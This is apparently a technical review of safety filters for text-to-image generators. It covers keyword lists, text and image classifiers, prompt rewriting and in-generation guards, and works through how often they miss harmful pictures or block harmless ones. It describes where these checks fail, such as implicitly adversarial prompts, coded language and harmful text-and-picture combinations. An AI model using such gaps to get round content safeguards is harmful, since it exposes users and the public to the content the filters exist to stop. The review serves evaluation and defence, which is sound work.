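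Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If no pictures are harmful, it flags 1 percent of them. If 0.5 percent are harmful, it flags about 1.4 percent, and more than two-thirds of the flagged pictures are false alarms. A test with 1,000 prompts cannot reliably distinguish these two cases.

The differences between versions also point to noise. If the flagged pictures resulted from links to unsafe training pictures, versions with more unsafe training data should have produced more of them, as they did on the adversarial prompts. But on the safe prompts, the lowest and highest rates, 0.5 and 1.5 percent, both came from versions whose training data contained 9.6 percent unsafe pictures.

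Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring how often harmless wording yields harmful images, but its models learned mostly from pictures made by other image generators, and no company offers them as a service. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the prompts. Sorting by text would put an implicitly adversarial prompt in the safe group, while sorting by the images it produces would put it in the unsafe group. If the safe group contained only prompts that nobody could associate with harm, the rate for everyday requests might be higher than the measured one.

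Even a very low rate can matter for a large service. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a service that generated a million pictures a day would produce 1,000 harmful ones each day, before any image filter removed them.

### Commercial systems

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 recent image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0. They used 669 requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as forged records or posters with dangerous medical advice. The generators refused an average of 2.45 percent of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 percent, and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest, at 0.45 percent.

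The pictures scored an average of 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully they realised the intended harm. Three AI models did the scoring, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 300 pictures.

These figures show how current commercial systems respond to harmful requests, not to harmless wording. Five reviewers checked each request for a clear harmful objective, and at least four had to approve it. Many of the resulting pictures also look innocent, because the harm comes from how someone might use them. A forged certificate, for example, falls outside the sexual, violent and hateful categories that most studies share.

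OpenAI's results for its own systems come closer to measuring how often harmless wording yields harmful images, although both are based on prompts chosen to cause failures. The 5 percent success rate against the prompt check of Images 2.0 comes from deliberate attempts to break the rules. The 0.7 percent rate of suggestive images on DALL·E 3 is closer to a rate of accidental failures, since the prompts had no sexual intent, but it covers only suggestive content on a model from 2023.

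We can't calculate a rate from reported incidents, such as the pictures that Midjourney produced from ordinary medical terms, without knowing how many people used the same terms and got acceptable pictures.

None of these results shows how often people who use a current commercial system get a harmful picture from a harmless request. Measuring that would require a random sample of real requests, run with all safeguards switched on. People would need to judge whether each prompt was harmless without seeing the picture it produced. The sample would also have to be large. If one request in 1,000 led to a harmful picture, a test of 1,000 requests would turn up no harmful pictures 37 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would take about 3,000 requests. The companies that run these systems are the most likely to have enough real requests for such a test.

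## Checks on the prompt

A prompt filter runs before the image is generated, so it can check only the user's words. But the image also depends on what the image model has learned. If a service forbids pictures of horses, its filter has to predict that "a jockey at the racetrack" will probably produce a horse, even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

### Keyword lists

A keyword filter blocks a prompt if it contains any word on a list. The list for the horse-free service would include "horse", "pony" and "mare", but the jockey prompt would pass. The company could add "jockey", "saddle" and "polo", but the filter would then block bicycle saddles, polo shirts and portraits of Marco Polo. Someone who described the rider in other words would also still get a horse.

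A blocklist can catch an association only after someone has noticed it and tied it to particular words. This can work for a code phrase with one well-known meaning. It works poorly for words with two senses, because the filter treats both alike, and it cannot detect a harmful combination of ordinary words. A list that bans "horses" also blocks "a field without horses", which happens to help because image models often draw the thing that the prompt rules out.

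Zhang and colleagues tested a keyword list on T2I-RiskyPrompt, their benchmark of plainly worded risky prompts. They had GPT-4o pick out the risky words in each prompt. For 11 of the 14 subcategories, they kept the 20 most frequent words. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they listed every name that appeared. The list detected 92.9 percent of the prompts, averaged over the subcategories. In two subcategories, a single word detected about 90 percent of the prompts.

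This test was very favourable to the check. The researchers took the words from the same prompts they then tested, which guaranteed the perfect scores for logos and cartoon characters. Most of the prompts had also gone through GPT-4o, which was told to emphasise the risky category and avoid symbolic descriptions, so words that reveal the category were probably more common than in users' own writing. Every prompt was risky, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

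A second result from Zhang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the first. The share of prompts that produced a risky image fell from 79.0 to 11.9 percent when the keyword filter was placed in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. But if the list detects 92.9 percent of prompts, fewer than 7.1 percent should produce a risky image, because some of the prompts it misses would produce nothing risky. The mismatch is largest for political figures, where the list detected 99.8 percent of prompts but 17.8 percent still led to a risky image. The filter may have matched words differently in the two tests.

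By contrast, Yang and colleagues deleted every ImplicitBench prompt that contained a word on a list of unsafe words, so a filter using the same list would detect none of the prompts that led to harmful images. Both detection rates, 93 percent and zero, follow largely from how the researchers chose their prompts. The zero rate is the better guide to implicitly adversarial prompts, because a prompt full of banned words would rarely read as harmless.

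### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores the whole prompt and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. It learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that no list contains. Another type of filter compares the prompt $x$ with a set $U$ of phrases that describe forbidden content, and flags it when

$$\max_{r \in U}\ \cos\big(f(x), f(r)\big) > \tau$$

Here $f$ is a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a single vector, and $\tau$ is the threshold. "A jockey at the racetrack" may lie close enough to "a person riding a horse" for the filter to flag it. A lower threshold would catch looser descriptions of riding but also flag more prompts about stables, saddlers and betting shops.

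These filters can detect associations that exist in language as well as in pictures, including those behind many settings and detailed descriptions. They are weaker on resemblances that exist only in pictures, such as that between flour and snow. A classifier can infer little about an artist's subjects from the artist's name unless it has learned the connection. It may also have been trained on the wrong kind of text. Quaye and colleagues tested two freely available classifiers on the Nibbler submissions. The Perspective API, which was trained to score online comments for qualities such as toxicity and insult, flagged 0.26 percent of the prompts, while a classifier trained on Reddit posts flagged 54 percent.

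The second one was hardly more useful. It caught 61 percent of the prompts that people considered unsafe, but it also flagged 48 percent of those they considered safe. A filter that flagged prompts at random would have caught 54 percent of each.

### Where people and classifiers disagree

For their main comparison, Quaye and colleagues used five proprietary text classifiers, each trained on one type of harm, and counted a prompt as unsafe if any classifier gave it a high score. This rule catches more harmful prompts than a single classifier would, but it also wrongly flags more harmless ones. If each classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, independently of the others, the five together would flag about 5 percent.

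A prompt or picture counted as safe by human judgment if at least three of the five raters called it safe. Otherwise it counted as unsafe, even if some raters were only unsure.

| People's rating of the prompt | Classifiers' rating | Share of submissions | Of these, images that people rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 14.8% | 73.1% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 32.8% | 86.7% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.6% | 37.1% |
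| Safe | Safe | 43.9% | 64.1% |

In 32.8 percent of the submissions, people rated the prompt unsafe and the classifiers did not. Where both rated the prompt safe, people still rated 64.1 percent of the images unsafe. Entrants submitted only prompts that had given them an image they considered harmful, so harmful images were bound to be common whatever the prompt's rating. Neither figure therefore measures how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

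Quaye and colleagues attribute the 32.8 percent to context that people notice and classifiers miss. Hindsight may explain part of it, because the raters had already judged the picture. They may have accepted some of the prompts the classifiers seemed to miss if they had seen only the text.

The classifiers flagged about 49 of the roughly 470 pairs in which people rated the prompt safe and the image unsafe, or one in ten. They flagged about 83 of the roughly 320 pairs in which people rated both safe, or one in four. Among prompts that people considered harmless, flagged prompts were therefore less likely than unflagged ones to produce a harmful image.

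The results for each type of attack suggest why. This table covers submissions for which at least two raters chose the label.

| Attack label | Submissions | Unsafe prompts that the classifiers caught | Safe prompts that they flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive terms | 376 | 55% | 38% |
| Visual similarity | 111 | 34% | 9% |
| No concrete attack | 660 | 21% | 17% |
| Coded language or symbols | 461 | 9% | 2% |

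The classifiers were highly sensitive to words for social groups, whether or not people saw a problem. Many entrants used such words when looking for stereotypes, and the raters often disagreed that the resulting pictures were harmful. Where raters saw no concrete attack, the classifiers flagged safe prompts almost as often as unsafe ones. Only nine submissions had the label for unsafe combinations, too few to calculate a useful rate.

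### Language models that judge intent

A language model can read the prompt alongside a written policy and judge what the user is trying to get. It has general knowledge that a small classifier lacks, so it may recognise the Eiffel Tower from a description, identify "the Iron Lady", or detect that two ordinary things make an offensive scene together. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 works in a similar way. The prompt check for Images 2.0 would have caught about 77 percent of the violating images in OpenAI's test of deliberate attempts to produce them.

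Judging intent more accurately doesn't prevent accidental violations. Someone who wants a portrait of a jockey and hasn't thought about horses has no forbidden intent. A model that judges this correctly will pass the prompt, and the horse will still appear in the image.

A language model that interprets prompts well can even be a worse filter than a cruder check. If a word has two senses, the language model picks the one that fits the sentence, while the image model may draw the other. The language model interprets "a field without horses" as a request for no horses, but the image model may draw them anyway. The filter could check what is likely to appear in the picture instead of what the user wants, but the language model would then have to predict the output of another model trained on different data.

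When a system expands the user's request, checking the expanded version as well may help. If the expansion turns "an iron lattice tower in Paris" into "the Eiffel Tower", even a keyword filter can catch the name.

### Rewriting the prompt

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes VALOR, a system that uses a language model to rewrite suspicious prompts instead of refusing them, and leaves other prompts unchanged.

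VALOR first checks the prompt against a list of more than 150 words. It then compares the prompt's meaning with reference phrases, using the formula above and a threshold of 0.32. A further check looks for elements that are harmless alone but harmful together, flagging a prompt that is close in meaning to both a sensitive place and an act that would be inappropriate there. The listed places include the Eiffel Tower and the listed acts include selling products, so this check could flag a prompt for a picture of a souvenir seller under the tower.

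Another step looks for prohibitions by analysing the sentence's grammar to see whether a word such as "forbidden" applies to unsafe content. On the horse-free service, "horses are forbidden on this path" would be such a prompt. The language model then rewrites the prompt, with different instructions for each problem. It removes openly unsafe content or replaces it with symbols, moves a misplaced activity to another setting, and turns a prohibition into a design for a warning sign. The horse prompt would become a sign with a crossed-out horse. If the finished picture fails a safety check, VALOR adds a request for a respectful illustration style and generates the picture once more.

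Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four language models and four image models. They built one set of 452 prompts whose intent is easy to misread, including health warnings, legal notices and history lessons. A second set had 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places, and 63 percent of these were unsafe. Detection was 92 to 100 percent accurate on the first set and 86 to 99 percent on the second. Accuracy depended heavily on the language model, and the smallest one missed about a third of the unsafe prompts in the first set.

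The researchers also tested the system on the second set with one part removed at a time. The full system missed 11.2 percent of unsafe prompts and flagged 6.5 percent of safe ones. Without the comparison of meanings, it missed 16.6 percent. Without the check on places and acts, which they had designed specifically for these prompts, it missed only 12.7 percent. That small difference may be noise, because the false-alarm rate also rose, to 8.5 percent. Any one check is enough to flag a prompt, so removing one shouldn't create new false alarms. Rewriting every prompt without any check missed no unsafe prompts but altered every safe one.

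VALOR also made the pictures safer, at least according to Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. On prompts from the 4chan forum, the share of safe pictures rose from 83.2 to 99.6 percent. On the sexual prompts from the user-written benchmark that Brack and colleagues searched, it rose from 67.9 to 92.7 percent, though another table in the same paper lists 100 percent for what appears to be the same test. VALOR removed 94.8 percent of the harmful content from those pictures according to a second classifier, and 98.5 percent according to a third.

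The safety checker is unreliable, since it flagged only 40 percent of the Nibbler images that people rated unsafe. On the prompts about sensitive places, it passed at least 84.9 percent of the images before any rewriting, although most of the prompts were unsafe. Either the models had not drawn the offending scenes or the checker could not recognise them. In both cases, a better score after rewriting is weak evidence that VALOR prevents this kind of harm.

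It is also hard to tell how much of the user's request the rewritten prompt keeps. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matches its text, and the score rose slightly on the sexual prompts, from 26.70 to 27.69. A picture that leaves out what the user asked for should match the request less well, so the score probably compares the picture with the rewritten prompt. The score did not change on ordinary photo captions. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 1.8 seconds to make a picture, so the slowest combination more than doubled the wait.

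### Refining the prompt after looking at a picture

A system that rewrites prompts without seeing the resulting picture can change a prompt that already worked, or miss an association that nobody would guess from the words. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates a picture first. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then checks the picture and the original prompt, and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. The image model uses each new prompt to generate another picture, up to three times in the main tests.

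For the jockey prompt, such a model could detect the horse in the image and rewrite the request. The method doesn't depend on why the horse appeared, so in principle it covers every kind of association, including accidental ones. The model still has to recognise the harm in the picture, and its new wording can fail too. Replacing "jockey" with "rider" leaves most of the association in place, and adding "without a horse" may not help at all, though the model may detect the failure in the next round.

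Jeon and colleagues trained the vision-language model in two stages. It first learned from decisions that GPT-4.1 had made about 3,390 risky prompts and their pictures. In the second stage it tried out its own rewrites and received a reward for good ones. The score of a picture $i$ for the original prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,i) = 1 - h(i) + \beta\, m(x,i)$$

where $h(i)$ is the harm score from an image classifier called Q16, $m(x,i)$ is CLIP's measure of how well the picture matches the original prompt, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. If a rewrite changes the picture from $i$ to $i'$, the reward is

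$$R(x,i') - R(x,i)$$

Keeping the picture instead earns a fixed 0.3, so the model should learn to rewrite a prompt only when the expected improvement in score is greater than 0.3.

For the main test, the researchers took 50 prompts in each of six categories from the same user-written benchmark. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was given these prompts without rewriting, Q16 or a nudity detector flagged 49 percent of the pictures as inappropriate. The table compares an earlier method that rewrites from the text alone with a smaller and a larger version of the new one. The match column shows how well the pictures fit the prompts, as scored by a separate model, BLIP.

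| Method | Inappropriate pictures | Match with the prompt | Prompts for which it kept a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only rewriting | 24% | 0.230 | – |
| Smaller model, one round | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| Smaller model, three rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| Larger model, one round | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| Larger model, three rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

More rounds made the pictures safer but less faithful to the request. The larger model was slightly less safe but stayed closer to the request. It also kept far more pictures, which matters because unnecessary rewriting was one of the faults Jeon and colleagues set out to fix. About half of the original pictures were already acceptable, so an ideal model would have kept about half in the first round, but the smaller model kept 8 percent. It may have learned this caution from GPT-4.1, which was instructed to be "extremely conservative"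 and to keep a picture only if the prompt looked safe as well.

This behavior requires extra computation. With three rounds, the smaller model ended without a picture to keep for 85 percent of the prompts, and each of those prompts required four pictures instead of one. For the larger model, the figure was 11 percent.

Q16 helped both train and evaluate the system, so the fall from 49 to 13 percent may partly reflect the model learning to score well on Q16. Because all the test prompts came from collections that researchers use to provoke harmful images, the results don't show how the method would affect an ordinary request, such as one for a picture of a field.

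### Why a stricter filter is not enough

An obvious response to missed prompts is to lower the threshold. The difficulty is that harmful requests are probably rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct blocks. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocked prompts that are really harmful is

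$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In an invented example, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it blocks 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4 percent of the blocked prompts are harmful. The table adds invented figures for a stricter and a looser setting.

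| Setting | Harmful prompts blocked, of 100 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 99,900 | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, 0.1% false alarms | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Catches 90%, 2% false alarms | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Catches 99%, 10% false alarms | 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

The strictest setting catches nine more harmful prompts than the middle setting but blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, or 888 for each additional harmful prompt caught. A filter that detects 90 percent of harmful prompts could block no more than about one in 1,100 harmless prompts if half of the prompts it blocks are to be harmful.

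Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain so many harmful prompts. On the set about sensitive places, where 63 percent of the prompts were unsafe, VALOR's error rates mean that about 96 percent of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would reduce that figure to 1.3 percent. VALOR might do better in ordinary use, since most harmless prompts don't involve sensitive places such as cathedrals or war memorials.

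Lowering the threshold may help very little with implicitly adversarial prompts. The Nibbler classifiers flagged harmless-looking prompts more often when the image was safe than when it was harmful, and a lower threshold doesn't correct the underlying scores. A text filter also can't separate a prompt's acceptable images from its forbidden ones when the difference comes from the starting noise. If a prompt produces a forbidden image only 5 percent of the time, blocking it prevents 19 acceptable images for every forbidden one.

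### Artists, medicine and education

False alarms most affect people whose ordinary subjects resemble forbidden ones, such as artists. The Nibbler submissions contain many artists' names and art terms, so a filter trained on them could start flagging ordinary illustration terms. Blocking a name such as Stubbs would prevent the horse pictures, but also every country house in his style. Zhao and colleagues point out that some names look innocent in text but still lead to unsafe pictures, so allowing every name isn't a solution either. A rewriter could replace the name with a description of the brushwork, but a user who wanted Stubbs might not accept the substitute.

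In medicine, the banned words are often the correct ones, as Midjourney's ban on terms from reproductive medicine showed. A cautious list can also flag harmless prompts on other subjects. VALOR's list contains "pills" and "baby", so it would flag prompts for a pharmacy leaflet or a birth announcement. It also contains "recipes", "tutorial" and "minor", which would flag prompts for a cookery class or the constellation Ursa Minor. VALOR would send these prompts to its rewriter, which might change very little, but a service that used the same list to block prompts would refuse them all.

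Teachers also have to show things that a policy forbids elsewhere. A history lesson may need a picture of a hate symbol in a museum case, and a lesson about a religion or a country has to name it. The Nibbler classifiers flagged 38 percent of the prompts that contained sensitive terms but that people considered safe. The same error affects anyone who mentions their nationality or faith when they request a portrait.

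VALOR's results on the set with health warnings and history lessons are more encouraging. With one of the language models, VALOR wrongly flagged 0 to 2 percent of the safe prompts, depending on the image model. But VALOR treats certain words as signs of good intent. These words are grouped under headings such as warnings, legal enforcement and historical education, and the test prompts fall into much the same groups. Prompts that doctors and teachers wrote for their own work would be a harder test.

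A false alarm does less damage if the filter's response is proportionate. If the filter wrongly flags a teacher's prompt, a refusal leaves the teacher with no picture, and an unannounced rewrite may produce the wrong one. A service could instead let an uncertain prompt through and check the image more strictly, so the teacher would notice nothing unless the picture itself was a problem.

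## Checks during generation and on the finished image

A prompt filter has to predict whether "a jockey at the racetrack" will produce a horse, but an image filter can check the picture for one. The check is the same whether the horse came from an artist's name, a double meaning or an ignored negation. If the same prompt produces one picture with a horse and one without, the image filter can block only the first.

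In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check would have caught 83 percent of the harmful pictures that got past the prompt check.

### Where people and image classifiers disagree

Quaye and colleagues ran seven proprietary image classifiers on the Nibbler submissions. They counted a picture as unsafe if any classifier gave it a probability of harm above 50 percent, and compared the results with the majority view of the five raters.

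| People's rating of the image | Classifiers' rating | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 60.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 9.9% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 3.7% |
| Safe | Safe | 25.7% |

The 9.9 percent in the second row means that the image classifiers missed about 14 percent of the pictures that people rated unsafe. They caught the other 86 percent, whereas the text classifiers caught only 31 percent of the prompts that people rated unsafe. The image classifiers also flagged about 13 percent of the pictures that people rated safe.

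Quaye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unsafe pictures that classifiers missed. Implicitly adversarial prompts may lead to pictures unlike those the classifiers learned from, or the harm may be too subtle for most classifiers to detect. There is no sign in the totals that harmless wording makes a picture harder to classify, since the gap between people and classifiers was smaller for prompts that people rated safe. For the 789 submissions with such prompts, people found about 470 unsafe pictures and the classifiers found about 457. For the 731 with prompts that people did not rate safe, people found about 603 and the classifiers found about 521. However, unsafe pictures that the classifiers missed and safe ones that they wrongly flagged can cancel out in these totals.

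Freely available filters can do much worse, as Stable Diffusion's own safety checker did on the Nibbler pictures. As a likely reason, Quaye and colleagues cite work by Rando and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the Stable Diffusion v1.4 filter and found that it blocks sexual content but not violence or gore.

These checks are also weak on mild or borderline content. Yang and colleagues found that the harmful pictures from closed systems were somewhat milder than those from open models, as we would expect if the closed systems' filters remove the clearest cases and let borderline ones through. Small objects are probably harder to detect too, because many classifiers shrink a picture and average its features over all positions. A horse that fills 2 percent of a landscape may barely affect the score. Checking the picture in sections would help, but each extra check adds another chance of a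 false alarm.

### Fixed classifiers and multimodal language models

A fixed classifier detects only the types of content it was trained to recognise, while a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can follow a written description of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on risky pictures generated from their T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark. The fixed classifiers were Q16, which Jeon and colleagues used in their work on rewriting, and a LAION detector of sexual content.

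The table shows the share of risky pictures that each detector recognised, for four of the 14 subcategories and on average. It includes the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open multimodal models.

| Detector | Explicit sexual | Bloody | Illegal trade | Logos | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 97.8% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 0.3% | 17.1% |
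| Q16 | 10.5% | 88.5% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3B, category definition | 97.4% | 91.9% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 3B, specific reason | 95.2% | 91.6% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 7B, category definition | 91.4% | 88.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 7B, specific reason | 60.4% | 83.1% | 65.7% | 89.8% | 76.5% |

The two fixed classifiers have nearly opposite strengths, so a service that used only one would miss many pictures that the other catches. The six language models tested did better on average, recognising 59 to 76 percent of the pictures even with only a general definition of each category. They did well on sexual and bloody pictures, which their developers had probably trained them to recognise, and badly on illegal trade, where a general definition doesn't indicate what the picture should contain.

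When given specific reasons, the six models recognised 77 to 92 percent of the risky pictures. People had written these reasons by examining pictures from each prompt and noting what made them risky, so the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a picture contained that element. Larger models were not reliably better, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became much worse at recognising explicit sexual pictures when given a specific reason.

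A service doesn't have a human explanation for each new prompt, especially when nobody expected the harmful picture. It could instead ask a model about every known risky element, but false alarms would add up. If the model answered 50 such questions about every picture and wrongly said yes to 0.5 percent of them, with independent errors, it would flag about 22 percent of harmless pictures. Zhang and colleagues' comparison can't show whether this would happen, because it covers only risky pictures, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent.

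Zhang and colleagues also placed the fixed classifiers behind Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of prompts that produced a risky picture fell from 79.0 percent to 66.2 percent with the LAION detector, 51.0 percent with Q16 and 17.0 percent with a text classifier. They conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. That holds for their prompts, which state the risky content plainly. The Nibbler results suggest the opposite, as expected, because people had tried to make those prompts look harmless.

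### Harm in the combination of picture and words

A picture of the Eiffel Tower and the words "scrap metal" are each harmless, but a picture of the tower behind a sign with those words is an insult. An image filter can recognise the tower and still miss the insult, because the insult depends on what the words mean beside the picture.

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this type of harm. They had GPT-4 write prompts for pictures that contain written words, removed prompts whose scene or wording was harmful by itself, and kept the strongest tenth. The resulting 1,400 prompts cover hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography.

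The nine models tested produced harmful pictures at rates from about 10 to 70 percent. DALL·E 3 was near the top, with harmful content in 68 percent of the pictures that OpenAI's safeguards let through. The safeguards blocked 23 percent of requests, so about half of all requests to DALL·E 3 produced a harmful picture.

These rates are approximate because GPT-4o judged the pictures, and it agreed with human labels on only 74.3 percent of a sample of 482. It wrongly flagged 24 percent of the safe pictures in that sample. Its error rate must vary between models, since the lowest measured rate for any model was only 7 percent.

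Models that wrote more legibly tended to have higher rates. DALL·E 3 reproduced the full requested wording exactly in only 8.6 percent of pictures, but misspelt words sometimes still conveyed the harmful meaning. Newer systems write far better, with GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2 reproducing more than 90 percent of the requested words in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If poor legibility held the older models back, this type of harm may now be easier to produce.

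Liu and colleagues then tested three image classifiers on 9,800 pictures from the seven open models. The baseline is the better of two trivial strategies, passing every picture or blocking every picture. The table shows the share of pictures the baseline sorted correctly and how many percentage points above or below it each classifier scored. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".

| Type of harm | Better trivial strategy | Q16 | Multi-category classifier | NSFW classifier |
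|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 59.9% (pass) | +5.1 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Physical harm | 57.5% (block) | +3.4 | −12.7 | −14.6 |
| Fraud | 59.7% (pass) | +1.3 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Pornography | 62.2% (pass) | +0.3 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

No classifier beat the baseline by more than about 5 points, and prompt filters did no better. On a mixed set of safe and unsafe prompts, passing every prompt would have been correct 80.0 percent of the time, and the best existing filter reached 80.3 percent. A safety classifier that used internal representations and was trained on about 5,000 examples made for this problem reached 80.0 percent. Access to a model's internals doesn't help much if the check can't detect the combined meaning.

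A check for this type of harm has to read the words, recognise the scene and predict how people would interpret the two together. GPT-4o reached 74 percent agreement with people, so a multimodal language model can do this to some extent. Current models may do it better, but the benchmark's results are too old to show by how much.

Written words can also change the rest of the picture. If a user asks for a road sign that warns of horses, the model may draw a horse in the field behind it, because it treats the wording on the sign as part of its instructions. Li and colleagues found this effect in all six recent models they tested. An image filter is more likely to catch this than the insulting sign, because the unwanted content is visible in the scene. Li and colleagues judged the pictures with a pair of image classifiers, which agreed with one human annotator on 82 percent of a sample and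 with another on 79 percent, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Rewriting the prompt helped much less when the harmful content was in the words to be written in the image than when the user asked for it directly. The rewriter has to keep those words to give users the text they asked for, but the words then still influence the rest of the picture. Li and colleagues propose a preliminary fix that weakens this influence during the early steps of generation. They report that it reduced the unwanted content in the open model FLUX-2-dev and largely preserved the writing, but applying it requires access to the model's internals.

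### Guards that act during generation

A guard can also use the numbers a model computes while generating a picture. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes several earlier examples. Safe Latent Diffusion uses classifier-free guidance to steer the latent away from unsafe content. SAFREE edits the prompt's vectors before the denoiser uses them, and FlowGuard stops generation if a half-finished picture looks unsafe. The paper's own system, also called InGuard, edits the vectors and runs a check partway through generation.

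InGuard first averages the text encoder's output vectors for all the prompt's tokens, and a small classifier grades the result for sexual content, gore and five copyrighted characters. If the sexual or gore grade is high enough, InGuard blocks the prompt. It edits the vectors of prompts that it classifies as risky but does not block, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The grading assigned the correct sexual-content grade to 93 to 94 percent of prompts, depending on the image model, compared with 89 and 91 percent for two separate text classifiers. It also raised fewer false alarms, at 4 to 7 percent compared with 8 and 13 percent. It adds far fewer parameters than the classifiers do.

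If the encoder has put features of a horse into the vector for "jockey", a classifier that works on that vector may detect them even though the prompt doesn't contain the word "horse". It can't detect a horse that only the denoiser would add.

To edit a risky prompt, InGuard first estimates which words carry the forbidden content. Suppose that the content is a horse. The system replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again and averages the vectors. It then measures $d_i$, the length of the part of the new average that lies outside the directions representing horses. A large $d_i$ suggests that token $i$ carried much of the horse. The score of a token is its $d_i$ relative to the mean for the other tokens:

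$$r_i = \frac{d_i}{\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}\, d_j}$$

The system then mixes the token's original vector $p_i$ with a version $\hat{p}_i$ from which it has removed the horse component:

$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat{p}_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - (1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold $r_i = 1+\alpha$. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply it rises and has different values above and below the threshold. InGuard changes a borderline token partially, while SAFREE replaces a token's vector completely or not at all.

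In "a brown horse in a field", the word "horse" should stand out. But if a prompt suggests a horse through "jockey", "saddle" and "polo" together, each word may contribute about equally. Their scores would then all be close to 1, so none would stand out as the word to edit. With a lower threshold, all three would be edited, but so would more harmless words in other prompts. This problem follows from the formula, and the *InGuard* experiments don't test for it.

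The edit often fails even on the prompts the researchers designed it for. Of the flagged prompts that had originally produced an unsafe picture, it led to a safe one for 30 to 68 percent, depending on the image model, compared with 21 to 58 percent for SAFREE. Even a safe picture may not show the rest of what the user wanted.

InGuard therefore checks the picture again about halfway through generation. The image models in the tests use a method called flow matching, in which the denoiser predicts a direction $v$ from the noisy latent $z$ towards the clean one. If $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent, the system can estimate the finished latent at any point:

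$$\hat{z} = z + (1-t)\,v$$

The model has already computed $v$, so the estimate takes only a little extra arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, which took nine steps to generate, the estimate showed a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, while the latent still looked like noise. A classifier then checks the estimate and stops generation if it finds forbidden content. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms, was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a similar classifier on finished pictures.

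This check depends less on the prompt's wording than InGuard's other two parts do. If a jockey prompt has produced the outline of a horse by the halfway point, the classifier can detect the horse whether the encoder or the denoiser supplied it. The classifier could still miss small details that appear only in the later steps.

### InGuard's results and near-boundary prompts

The researchers tested InGuard on five open models with 10,000 prompts, most of which a vision-language model had written as descriptions of real pictures. Some of the harmless prompts come close to a forbidden category, such as one describing a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon. Without a guard, the models produced risky pictures for no more than 3.2 percent of any type of harmless prompt. An AI model judged these pictures, so some of them may be false alarms.

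The table compares InGuard with a conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished image. The ranges cover the five models.

| Measure | No guard | Conventional filters | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that ended safely | 44–57% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or noticeably changed | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |
| Added parameters | – | 371 million | About 100 million |

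A blocked request counts as safe. InGuard was only 0 to 1.6 percentage points safer than the conventional filters. Its main advantage was that it interfered with far fewer harmless requests.

Part of that advantage may come from how the filters were configured. The researchers chose InGuard's blocking thresholds separately for each image model, while the conventional text filter blocked every prompt at or above one fixed grade. InGuard sends many prompts in that range to be edited instead. A conventional filter with a higher threshold, or one that passed borderline prompts on to the image check, might also have interfered with fewer users.

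The count of disturbed requests also leaves out prompts labelled risky that produced a safe picture without any guard. Medical or historical prompts could easily fall into this group, so the figures may miss some of the users whom false alarms affect most. However, the harmless prompts include some deliberately written to be borderline, so the disturbance rate for everyday requests could be lower than 2.6 percent.

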